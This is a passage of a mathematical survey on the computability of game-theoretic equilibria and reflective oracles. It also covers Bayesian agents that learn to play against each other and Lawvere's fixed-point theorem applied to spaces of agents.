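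His general charge is also too broad. Every finite game with computable payoffs has a computable equilibrium, and a single program can find one for any finite game whose payoffs are fractions. In continuous games, exact equilibria require weak König's lemma, but approximate ones do not. *On the Foundations of Mathematical Economics* (Rosser 2010) lists the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem among the results that Velupillai examines from a constructive standpoint. That theorem is equivalent to ACA₀, and Peng and Peng have proved without it that continuous games have equilibria.

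For applied modelling, the gap between approximate and exact equilibria is a more serious problem than the axioms. Herbert Scarf's algorithm searches a fine mesh in the manner of Sperner's lemma and finds prices at which the market very nearly clears. This result is constructive and may be all that a modeller wants, but those prices need not be close to equilibrium prices. Etessami and Yannakakis show that even in an economy with a single equilibrium and explicit demand formulas, it can be very hard to tell whether a good's equilibrium price is close to 0 or close to 1.

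How much this matters to economics depends on who has to find the equilibrium. An economist can test a theory that predicts equilibrium play without being able to compute an equilibrium, because if a set of strategies is not an equilibrium, a finite calculation will show it. Crook and Pauly accept that theorems as strong as weak König's lemma are compatible with theories that are falsifiable in this sense. They argue that game theory should meet a stricter standard because it describes equilibria as the outcome of the players' own decisions, which the players have to compute.

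## Reflective oracles: programs that predict programs like themselves

Nash's theorem does not cover how players predict each other's choices. Suppose both players of matching pennies are deterministic programs with unlimited time and access to each other's source code. If each simulates the other to predict its choice, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes. A better method of prediction would not help, because whichever sides they choose, one player would do better by switching.

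The same problem arises with a single program. Suppose a program P takes any program, always stops with a prediction of 0 or 1, and is right about every program that outputs one of these. We can write a program D that runs P on D's own source code and outputs the opposite of the prediction. (Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program contain a description of itself.) Whatever P predicts about D is wrong. An oracle for the halting set can predict D and all other ordinary programs, but not programs that themselves consult the halting set.

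### Letting the oracle toss a coin

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) removes the contradiction by allowing the predictor to randomize. Programs in its model can toss coins and consult an oracle. They give the oracle a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a fraction p, to find out whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes. Each call is independent of the others.

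Suppose a program M queries the oracle about whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making 1 − q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2. The oracle is allowed to answer at random here because M's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly 1/2.

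Other self-contradicting programs can change the value of q, but they don't bring the contradiction back. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 1/2, q must be 0.7. If M asks the original question twice and outputs 1 only when both answers are no, (1 − q)² must equal 1/2, so q is an irrational number, about 0.29. If M asks 1,001 times and contradicts the majority, a consistent value of q still exists, because the chance of a majority of yeses rises continuously from 0 to 1 as q does and must equal 1/2 at some point.

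### What the oracle must answer

A program may run forever, so its probabilities of outputting 1 and 0 can add up to less than 1. Write O(M, p) for the probability that the oracle O answers yes to the query (M, p), and count a program together with its input as a program. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call O reflective if, for every program M with access to O and every fraction p between 0 and 1,

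P(M outputs 1) > p implies O(M, p) = 1, and

P(M outputs 0) > 1 − p implies O(M, p) = 0.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, and may answer anything in between. An earlier version, described in *Forum Digest* (jessicata 2015), required the answer no for any program that fails to stop with some oracle, which made the oracles harder to use for prediction.

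*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition from the 2015 paper. Each program has a single cutoff, in this example somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle answers yes below the cutoff and no above it, and may randomize only at the cutoff itself. A program can find the cutoff to any accuracy by bisection, asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. If it asks about the cutoff itself, either answer leaves the cutoff at one end of the remaining interval. Treating the cutoff as the probability of a 1 turns M's incomplete probabilities into a proper distribution.

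This completion lets an ideal predictor belong to the class of things it predicts. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, averages the forecasts of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. The average is harder to compute than the forecasts, and Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that if every program gets the same deterministic oracle, the average is still harder to compute than the new forecasts. With a reflective oracle, a completed version of the average is one of the forecasts being averaged. Kusum proves that this predictor learns partial patterns, such as a rule that every even bit repeats the bit before it, even if no program could produce the odd bits. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn that rule.

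### A fixed point in infinitely many dimensions

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. In the first, query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers yes to (M, p). In the second, eval(M) is a candidate for the probability that M outputs 1. They treat every intermediate state of a computation as a program, which lets them check eval one step at a time. Choosing a value for every entry in both lists gives a point in an infinite-dimensional cube.

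They then define a function f that takes each point to the set of its acceptable revisions. The revised query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if eval(M) is below p, and it may be anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The revised eval(M) depends on what M does next. If M stops with output 1 or 0, the value is that output. If M takes a deterministic step to a state N, the value is eval(N). If M tosses a coin that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise, the value is

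r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).

If M consults the oracle, the same formula applies, with r equal to the current probability of a yes.

A fixed point of a set-valued function is a point contained in its own image, so a fixed point of f is one of its own acceptable revisions. At such a point, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within t steps. These bounds are trivial for t = 0, and following M for one step extends them from t to t + 1, so they hold for every t. If M outputs 1 with probability above p, then eval(M) is above p, so query(M, p) is 1. The condition for output 0 follows similarly, so the query values define a reflective oracle. For a program that only loops, the equations reduce to eval(M) = eval(M), and any value of eval(M) satisfies them.

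Brouwer's theorem does not apply to f, because the answers jump between 0 and 1 when eval(M) crosses p. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem covers set-valued functions on a compact convex set. It requires every image to be non-empty, closed and convex, and the graph to be closed, meaning that if points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in f(xₙ) converge to y, then y lies in f(x). Ky Fan extended the theorem to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. The graph of f is closed because f allows every answer from 0 to 1 when eval(M) equals p. If the limiting value of eval(M) is above p, the values are eventually above p, so the revised answers are eventually 1 and their limit is 1.

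### Whether this needs the axiom of choice

Leike and colleagues write that the 2015 proof uses the axiom of choice. The obvious place to use it is in showing that the cube is compact, but ZF proves this without choice. Compactness usually follows from Tychonoff's theorem that every product of compact spaces is compact, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice over ZF. But there are only countably many programs and fractions, so this cube is a product of countably many intervals. Shioji and Tanaka note that the compactness of such a cube is equivalent over RCA₀ to weak König's lemma, which ZF proves.

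Countability also fills a gap in the original argument, which uses convergent sequences to test whether a graph is closed. In a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein 2015), Cole Wyeth pointed out that this test is justified if a distance function defines the space's topology. A countable product of intervals has such a function, but a larger product may not. Wyeth and colleagues include this justification in their version of the proof.

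The fixed-point theorem does not need choice either. Shioji and Tanaka prove in WKL₀ that every continuous function from the infinite-dimensional cube to itself has a fixed point. Their theorem does not cover set-valued functions, so we replace each jump of f with a steep ramp. For each n, let the revised answer to (M, p) rise linearly from 0 to 1 as eval(M) goes from p − 1/n to p + 1/n. The new function is continuous, and its fixed points meet all the requirements except that the oracle may also randomize when eval(M) is within 1/n of p. The points that meet this relaxed requirement form a closed set, which shrinks as n grows but is never empty. By compactness, some point belongs to all these sets, and it gives a reflective oracle. WKL₀ therefore proves that reflective oracles exist.

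### Searching a tree of partial oracles

Leike and colleagues give a second proof, which yields an algorithm that converges to a reflective oracle. They number all the queries and define a partial oracle of level k as an assignment of probabilities to the first k queries, each probability a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. To test a partial oracle, the algorithm runs the programs in those queries for k steps, abandons any run that makes a query outside the first k, and allows a margin for rounding. This gives lower bounds on each program's probabilities of outputting 1 and 0. The partial oracle passes if it satisfies the two reflective conditions with these bounds in place of the true probabilities.

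A partial oracle of level k + 1 extends one of level k if their probabilities for the first k queries differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Each partial oracle has finitely many extensions, so the partial oracles form a finitely branching tree. The program moves down the tree through partial oracles that pass the test and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. It revises its choice at each level only finitely often, since there are finitely many choices and some infinite path exists. The final choices form a sequence that converges to an oracle O. If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the lower bounds eventually exceed p, and from then on every partial oracle in the sequence gives (M, p) probability 1. The same holds for output 0, so O is reflective, and it is limit computable.

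Leike and colleagues call this proof constructive in the paper, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls it "new". "New" is the better word, because the proof relies on the earlier proof. To show that the tree has an infinite path, Leike and colleagues take a reflective oracle, which exists by the fixed-point theorem, and round its probabilities.

Nash's theorem for finite games can fill this gap. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn a finite set of queries into a game, provided that the programs in those queries call the oracle at most B times and only on queries in the set. Each query (M, p) has a player who chooses yes or no. The payoff for yes is the probability that M outputs 1, and the payoff for no is p, so in equilibrium the player answers as a reflective oracle would. If a program calls the oracle twice on the same query, its output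 can depend on the square of a probability, but a player's expected payoff in a finite game cannot depend on the square of another player's probability. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give each player B copies. Each copy plays a variant of matching pennies against its own extra player, which forces the copy to use the same probability as the original. For n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players.

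To reach level k of the tree, we list the first k queries, stop every program after k steps or at its first oracle call outside this list, and count an unfinished run as an output of 0. An equilibrium of the resulting game, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, passes the test at level k, and coarser roundings of the same equilibrium pass at every earlier level. So the tree has branches of every finite length, and the argument uses only finite objects until we ask for an infinite path.

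### Uncomputable, but not a halting oracle

Even with this repair, no existence proof can be constructive in the strict sense. Such a proof would yield a program that computes the oracle's probabilities to any accuracy, and no reflective oracle O has such a program. If O had one, a program T could use it to compute O(T, 1/2) to within 1/3, then output 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T tosses no coins and always stops, so its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, and O(T, 1/2) must have the same value if O is reflective. An error of up to 1/3 is too small to confuse 0 with 1, so T outputs the opposite of the oracle's prediction, which contradicts the assumption that O is reflective. Agents with a reflective oracle can therefore sample its answers but cannot access the probabilities behind them.

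Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to compare reflective oracles with the halting set. Suppose some program with access to a limit computable reflective oracle O could decide whether any given program stops, with a better than even chance of being right each time. Programs could then use O to find the more likely verdict with certainty, and so compute the halting set without error. But anything limit computable can be computed from the halting set, including O's probabilities, so T could again calculate O(T, 1/2) to within 1/3 and do the opposite. Leike and colleagues conclude that no program solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

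Some reflective oracles do solve the halting problem, however. Take an infinite list of programs that loop forever. A reflective oracle may give any answer about these, so let it answer yes about the nth program on the list if the nth of all programs halts, and no otherwise. The 2015 proof lets us fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and find suitable answers to the rest, so this oracle exists, and any program with access to it can compute the halting set. By the argument above, the oracle isn't limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues note more generally that every probability measure on infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle.

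### As hard as finding a path through a tree

Reflective oracles vary widely in power, but every one has PA degree, and any oracle of PA degree can compute a reflective one. No proof of this equivalence seems to have been published, so the argument is worked out here. The nearest statement, in a comment on the online post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, is that low reflective oracles exist.

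If an assignment of probabilities is not reflective, a finite calculation can show this. Suppose that M outputs 1 with probability above p but O(M, p) is below 1. Then for some t, the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps is already above p. Checking both this and that O(M, p) is below 1 requires only finitely many values of O, each to finite accuracy. The same kind of calculation detects violations of the second condition. A program can therefore list regions of the cube that together contain exactly the assignments that fail, so the set of reflective oracles is effectively closed.

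If we write the probabilities in binary, the reflective oracles become the infinite paths of a computable binary tree. Since reflective oracles exist, the tree is infinite, and an oracle of PA degree can compute a path through it. The low basis theorem also applies, so some reflective oracle is low.

The converse uses a problem that Scott Aaronson named consistent guessing. Given a program M that outputs 1, outputs 0 or runs forever, we must answer 1 or 0. If M stops, our answer must match its output, and if M runs forever, either answer is acceptable. This is the task of the impossible predictor P. With a reflective oracle O, we can estimate O(M, 1/2) to within 1/3 and guess 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If M stops, O(M, 1/2) equals its output, so the guess is right. A program that can only sample the oracle's answers can query the oracle once for each M and record the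 reply.

*Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, a survey of machine learning from examples, defines PA oracles essentially by their ability to solve this problem. Consistent guesses lead to a path through an infinite computable binary tree. At each node, the oracle guesses the output of a program that explores both branches level by level, outputs 1 if the left branch ends first, and outputs 0 if the right one does. The path goes right if the guess is 1 and left if it is 0. If one branch is finite, the program stops and the guess avoids that branch. If both are infinite, the program never stops, but either direction is safe.

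Both halves of the argument still work if every program can also consult a fixed set X. Over RCA₀, weak König's lemma is therefore equivalent to the statement that every X has a reflective oracle for programs that can consult it. The constructions are also uniform, so finding a reflective oracle for a given X is equivalent to finding a path through a given tree. By the result of Brattka and colleagues, it is therefore also equivalent to finding a fixed point of a given continuous map from the square to itself. The 2015 proof uses a fixed-point theorem in infinitely many dimensions, but finding a reflective oracle is no harder than finding a Brouwer fixed point in two dimensions.

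Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any uncomputable measure is computable with every reflective oracle. Effective closedness also implies that none is. Jockusch and Soare proved in 1972 that for any uncomputable set, every infinite computable binary tree has a path that does not compute it, and their method also works for measures.

### Oracles for programs with a time limit

Reflective oracles are limit computable at best, so another online post, *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, proposes a computable substitute that only has to be right about programs that stop soon enough.

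The obvious version, which covers all programs that run in polynomial time, is still too powerful. Let A be a program that runs for an enormous but finite time, and let E(n) be a program that simulates A for n steps. If A stops within n steps, E(n) returns A's output. If not, E(n) queries the oracle for the output of E(2ⁿ) and returns that. Writing 2ⁿ takes only about n steps, so every program in this chain runs in polynomial time relative to its own input. But the step limit grows exponentially with each call, so some program in the chain simulates A to the end. The oracle would therefore have to predict every program that stops, however long it takes.

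The post therefore fixes a limit C for the whole chain. A C-reflective oracle must be right about every program that halts within C steps when run with access to that same oracle, but it may answer anything about other programs. Only finitely many queries can be written down in C steps, and the post argues that an equilibrium among the answers therefore exists and is computable.

These oracles would still be powerful. Suppose a puzzle has exponentially many candidate solutions, each easy to check, and a program picks one at random and outputs 1 if it works. A single query about this program, with a small enough threshold, reveals whether any candidate works. The post also claims that, with such an oracle, any problem solvable with a given amount of memory can be solved in time proportional to that amount. Each program in a chain simulates a few steps of the computation, then puts the resulting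 memory contents into a query about the next program.

A commenter on the post found the proof of the memory result unclear. They also found the existence proof not rigorous, but expected it to work. They wanted an upper bound on what the oracles can do, which the post does not give. The memory argument looks sound if the simulated computation always stops, because every answer in the chain is then certain and no errors build up.

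The game that Fallenstein and colleagues built for finite sets of queries can repair the existence proof. We stop every program after C steps, count an unfinished run as an output of 0, and answer no to any query too long to write in C steps. Each program then makes at most C calls, and an equilibrium of the game supplies the remaining answers. The cut-off doesn't affect programs that stop in time, so the oracle is right about them. The game's payoffs are fractions, so a computer can calculate the equilibrium probabilities to any number of digits. But the number of possible queries grows exponentially with C, and the number of players grows with it. A much faster method is unlikely to exist, since even one query can settle a puzzle with exponentially many candidate solutions.

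## Agents that learn to play against each other

A reflective oracle answers questions about any program that a player can name, but a player rarely knows which program an opponent is running. Nash's theorem shows that equilibrium strategies exist, but not how players would come to use them. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game and update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule will eventually play almost as in an equilibrium, provided that their initial beliefs do not rule out the truth.

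### A grain of truth

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, finitely many players repeat a finite game forever. Each knows their own payoffs, sees every move, and gives later payoffs less weight. A strategy here assigns probabilities to a player's next actions after every possible history of play. Each player starts with a probability distribution over each opponent's strategies, treating the opponents as independent, then updates these beliefs during play and always plays a best reply to them.

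The theorem requires that any event with positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. Players meet this condition if they give their opponents' true strategies some positive weight, however small, called a "grain of truth". When the condition holds, for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a round after which the players' moves follow nearly the same probabilities as in some ε-equilibrium of the repeated game.

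Learning works because a player's forecasts cannot be badly wrong too often. Let μ(h) be the true probability of a history h, and ξ(h) the probability that the player's beliefs give it. If the beliefs give the truth weight w, then ξ(h) ≥ w·μ(h), so

log₂(μ(h)/ξ(h)) ≤ log₂(1/w).

The average of the left-hand side is a sum with one term per round, and each term measures how much worse the player's forecast was than the true probabilities. No term is negative, and the total never exceeds log₂(1/w). If w is one in a million, the total is at most 20 bits, so on average at most 200 rounds can have terms larger than a tenth of a bit. The bound does not limit how late these rounds can come. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had already shown in 1962 that forecasts of the entire future, not only of the next move, converge to the truth.

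A best reply to accurate forecasts is nearly a best reply to the opponents' real strategies. But players can check their forecasts only against moves that someone makes, so they may stay wrong forever about how an opponent would answer a move nobody tries. The theorem therefore compares the course of play, not the players' strategies, with an equilibrium. That equilibrium is also one of the repeated game. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) explains that players who care only about the current round converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game, but patient players may not.

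### A class that contains its own best replies

Each player chooses a best reply to its beliefs about the other players' strategies, so those beliefs must cover strategies that the others chose in the same way. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains best replies to beliefs over that class.

Leike and colleagues give the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a small example. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more in that round by defecting, whatever the opponent does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The class consists of trigger strategies, which defect forever from some fixed round, or from the round after the opponent first defects if that comes sooner. One of them never defects first. If a player expects the opponent to use one of these strategies, the best reply to a defection is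 to defect forever, since the opponent will do the same. Until someone defects, the player only has to decide when to defect first. For example, a player who is almost sure that the opponent will defect in round 100 should defect in round 99. So the best replies are trigger strategies too, and two such players either cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on.

If tit-for-tat is added to the trigger strategies, a player's best reply may no longer be in the set. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a patient player has just defected against an opponent who probably plays tit-for-tat. With the usual payoffs, the best reply is to accept one round of retaliation and cooperate from then on. A trigger strategy would never return to cooperation, and tit-for-tat would answer the retaliation with another defection.

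We also can't include all strategies, because there are uncountably many and no distribution gives each of them positive weight. There are only countably many computable strategies, but beliefs that cover all of them are uncomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for Solomonoff induction, which averages the forecasts of all programs. Suppose a program could calculate these forecasts. A second program could then print, at every step, whichever bit had the lower forecast probability. The predictor would give the first n bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But it also gives the second program some fixed positive weight w, so that probability can never fall below w, which is a contradiction once 2⁻ⁿ is less than w.

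AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to agents that act. It averages over all environments that programs can generate and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar construction to show that AIXI is not computable. If it were, an environment could simulate AIXI, give no reward while the agent did what AIXI would do, and give the maximum reward forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But it gives this environment a fixed weight, so deviating would have a higher expected reward, which contradicts AIXI's rule for choosing actions. Two AIXI agents that interact therefore have no grain of truth about each other, because each is computationally more powerful than any environment in the other's class.

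### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

John Nachbar showed in papers of 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty isn't specific to computable strategies. Wyeth and colleagues summarize his result as a conflict between four conditions on a class of strategies:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of actions.
- For every randomized strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that uses only actions to which the randomized strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
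- The class always contains an ε-best reply.

No class meets all four conditions in a game like matching pennies. In such a game, no action is always at least as good as the others, and the most a player can guarantee with a definite choice is less than the least they could secure if they could predict their opponents' choices.

Matching pennies shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the first player, who wins if the sides match, uses a deterministic strategy s that is nearly a best reply. Swapping heads and tails in s gives the second player a strategy that always shows the opposite side, so s loses every round. But this strategy belongs to the class, so the first player learns to predict it and could win nearly every round by matching the prediction, which means s was not nearly a best reply.

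### Best replies with a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem in 2016 by fixing a reflective oracle O and using the class of all strategies that a program with access to O can carry out. Some of these programs may run forever and leave probabilities missing, which are filled in using the oracle's answers. The class contains all computable strategies, including randomized ones. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it also contains a strategy ζ that represents a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. For every strategy π in the class, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it.

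We still need best replies. Suppose a player has two actions, a and b, with expected future rewards V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1. A program with access to O can calculate these values to any accuracy by planning enough rounds ahead, because later rounds have little weight. But it cannot always tell which value is larger, which is the LLPO problem again. Leike and colleagues solve it with one more call to the oracle. They construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

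(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2

and ask the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The player chooses a if the answer is yes and b if it is no. The oracle can answer at random only if the values are equal, and then either action is a best reply. With more than two actions, the player can compare them in pairs.

The construction assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that a program can calculate both the weight of each future round and the total weight of all the rounds after it. All the agents must use the same oracle.

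Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class violates the condition on deterministic strategies. With all programs numbered, a strategy can query the oracle in round t for the move program t would make after the history so far, then make the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the class is program t for some t, so in round t it takes an action that this strategy would never take after the same history.

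Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both sides have exactly the same expected reward. If we add a small random real number to each payoff, exact ties have probability zero, and players fail to learn to predict each other. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains, the oracle can create exact ties, because it determines how to complete the programs that never stop, and these completions affect the players' beliefs. The class is also countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs. These replies are correct, but they show how much the shared oracle contributes, since it contains a solution to the players' circular reasoning before they make their first move.

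### When the players know the game

Leike and colleagues wrote, without proof, that convergence in repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem if all players know the game and know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence and show that players need not know that the others are Bayesian. Their theorem covers any computable, infinitely repeated game in which everyone sees every action. Each player uses ζ as their belief about each opponent and plays a best reply from the class. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, for every ε > 0, play eventually resembles an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time.

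Players who know each other's programs do not need to learn how the others play. Each program can obtain its own description, use the oracle to calculate what the others will do, and play a best reply. Wyeth and colleagues show that the resulting strategies form an exact equilibrium, even after histories that never occur. This works for any computable game with finitely many players, repeated or not.

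### When they do not

A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn the rules. Leike and colleagues describe two players of repeated matching pennies who don't know what game they are playing. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, and the second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But each initially considers it highly probable that any departure from its current habit would end all rewards forever. Neither ever tests this belief, so both keep playing as before, although their beliefs give the truth positive weight.

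Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The player picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then updates its beliefs and picks again. Each period must be long enough to cover all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight, and this fraction must shrink to zero over time. The player sometimes acts on unlikely hypotheses, so its false beliefs about untried actions do not last forever.

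If every player uses Thompson sampling over all environments that programs with access to O can generate, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best reply converges to 1. This holds for any computable game with finitely many players, even if the players don't know at the start that anyone else exists. Wyeth and colleagues also require that a program can calculate the initial weights to any accuracy and that the weights add up to exactly 1. Solomonoff's weights add up to less than 1, so an attempt to pick an environment using them could run forever.

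This theorem compares a player's strategy with the best one available from the current position, so a player can meet its standard even after making an irreversible mistake while exploring. Players also need not learn what would happen after moves they stop making, so the equilibrium may not hold for histories that do not occur.

### How uncomputable are the learners?

If the reflective oracle is limit computable, all the strategies in these theorems are limit computable too. This compares well with AIXI, as the table below shows. Each entry is a level known to be enough for an agent that plans over an infinite future. Level 0 means computable, and level 1 means limit computable, which is equivalent to computable with a halting oracle. Level 2 means computable with an oracle for the halting problem of programs that use a halting oracle, and level 3 repeats this step.

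| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, counting every reward received | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that knows its computable environment | 1 | 0 |
| Bayesian agent with a limit computable reflective oracle | 1 | 1 |

Leike and Hutter proved the bounds in the first three rows, and the last row follows from the 2016 construction. Exact optimality requires an extra level in the first three rows because the agent must break ties consistently, and recognizing a tie is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. The agent with a reflective oracle doesn't have to recognize ties, since it may choose at random when one occurs. A deterministic best reply also exists, but it typically lies outside the class.

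Another problem with the original definition of AIXI is that it counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action yields a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another yields a tiny reward and the environment continues without further rewards. An agent following the original definition takes the tiny reward. Counting every reward received corrects this and lowers the level by one.

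Solomonoff induction behaves similarly. Its forecasts of the next symbol are limit computable. For some choices of the underlying programming language, they are no longer limit computable if we remove the programs that print only finitely many symbols, because removing them requires knowing which programs print forever.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it. The players here meet that standard. They need no axioms beyond those for the oracle, because their beliefs and best replies are programs that call it. WKL₀ proves that a reflective oracle exists. If the players use a low reflective oracle, none of their strategies can compute the halting set.

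The shared oracle is harder to defend. Wyeth and colleagues call it a critical assumption that is hard to justify for people, though they suggest it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Predictors that also predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what others will do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, since either player would gain by changing only their own choice.

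In the first construction by Meulemans and colleagues, the agents and the game all run as programs with access to the same reflective oracle. The agents may start with different beliefs and can plan over an infinite future. The researchers prove that the agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its choices reveal, and those beliefs are nearly correct about the course of play.

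The second construction replaces the reflective oracle with a "reflective universal inductor" oracle, which answers queries about a single predictor. This predictor averages the forecasts of programs that may consult the same oracle. Programs that never produce another bit contribute nothing to the next forecast, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. But all agents must share the same initial beliefs, and each program must limit its number of queries before each bit of output. The agents can therefore plan only approximately and only finitely many steps ahead. They still converge to an approximate equilibrium of the same kind if their planning horizon grows without limit and their errors shrink to zero.

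The limit on queries removes a discontinuity. Without one, a program that repeats a query until it gets a yes stops with probability 1 if a yes has any chance, and never stops if it has none. With a limit, the predictor's forecasts vary continuously with the oracle's probabilities, as a fixed-point argument requires.

Proving that this oracle exists may need stronger axioms than proving that a reflective oracle exists. A finite calculation can detect any violation of the conditions for a reflective oracle, which is why an oracle of PA degree can compute a reflective oracle. But detecting a wrong "yes" from the new oracle may require knowing that certain programs never produce another bit. A halting oracle can determine this, so the earlier existence argument appears to work for the new oracle in ACA₀. It is unclear whether WKL₀ is enough.

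Meulemans and colleagues also show that the growing planning horizon matters. If an agent always plans the same number of steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour beyond them, there are computable environments and choices of programming language for which it never converges to a best reply, even to its own beliefs. Convergence to a subjective equilibrium is also a weak result when the agents do not know the game. For any game and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium, because each agent may believe that any deviation would be disastrous. Thompson sampling solves this problem for ordinary agents, but adapting it to agents that treat their own choices as evidence remains future work.

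## A space of agents that contains every continuous policy

The agents described so far could predict one another because they shared a reflective oracle. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant asked whether a suitable topology could serve a similar purpose. (A topology on a set determines which functions on it are continuous.) The problem is whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X onto the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1]. A surjection is a map that reaches every point of its target.

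Each point of X stands for an agent, which observes one other agent and then takes one of two actions, possibly at random. E(x, y) is the probability that agent x takes the first action when it observes agent y. Agent x's policy is the function from X to [0,1] that sends y to E(x, y). Garrabrant wants E to be continuous, so that a small change in either agent changes the probability only slightly. Surjectivity means that every continuous function g from X to [0,1] is the policy of some agent x, that is, E(x, y) = g(y) for all y.

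Without continuity this would be impossible, because every set has more functions to [0,1] than elements. Requiring continuity can exclude enough functions to avoid that problem. The real line, for example, has exactly as many points as it has continuous functions to [0,1].

### Lawvere's theorem

Counting is not the only possible objection. A space of agents that contains every policy looks like an easy target for a diagonal argument, in which an agent does the opposite of what the table E predicts. William Lawvere found the common core of such arguments in 1969. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, presents it with a table. Suppose the rows of a table E include every permitted function from A to B, and let g be a permitted function from B to itself. Define h(x) = g(E(x, x)), which reads the diagonal of the table and applies g. If h is permitted, it is some row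 a of the table, so

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)),

and E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Diagonal arguments use the contrapositive of this theorem. If B is {0, 1} and g swaps 0 and 1, then g has no fixed point, so no table can contain every function from A to B, which is Cantor's theorem. But if B is [0, 1] and all functions must be continuous, every g has a fixed point, so the argument gives no contradiction. The agent that tries to do the opposite of the prediction uses g(p) = 1 − p, and when it observes itself it takes each action with probability 1/2, the fixed point of g.

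The choice of the interval matters because no space X has a continuous surjection onto the continuous functions from X to the circle. This follows from the fact that a quarter-turn of the circle is continuous and has no fixed point. Garrabrant recommends checking any proposed solution against the circle, since a construction that would work equally well there is wrong.

Garrabrant's other reason for posing the problem was that, if X exists, Lawvere's theorem proves Brouwer's theorem for the interval. Lawvere's theorem underlies Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the unsolvability of the halting problem. Brouwer's theorem and its relatives imply that Nash equilibria and reflective oracles exist. A solution would connect these two families of results, but only in one dimension, where RCA₀ already proves Brouwer's theorem.

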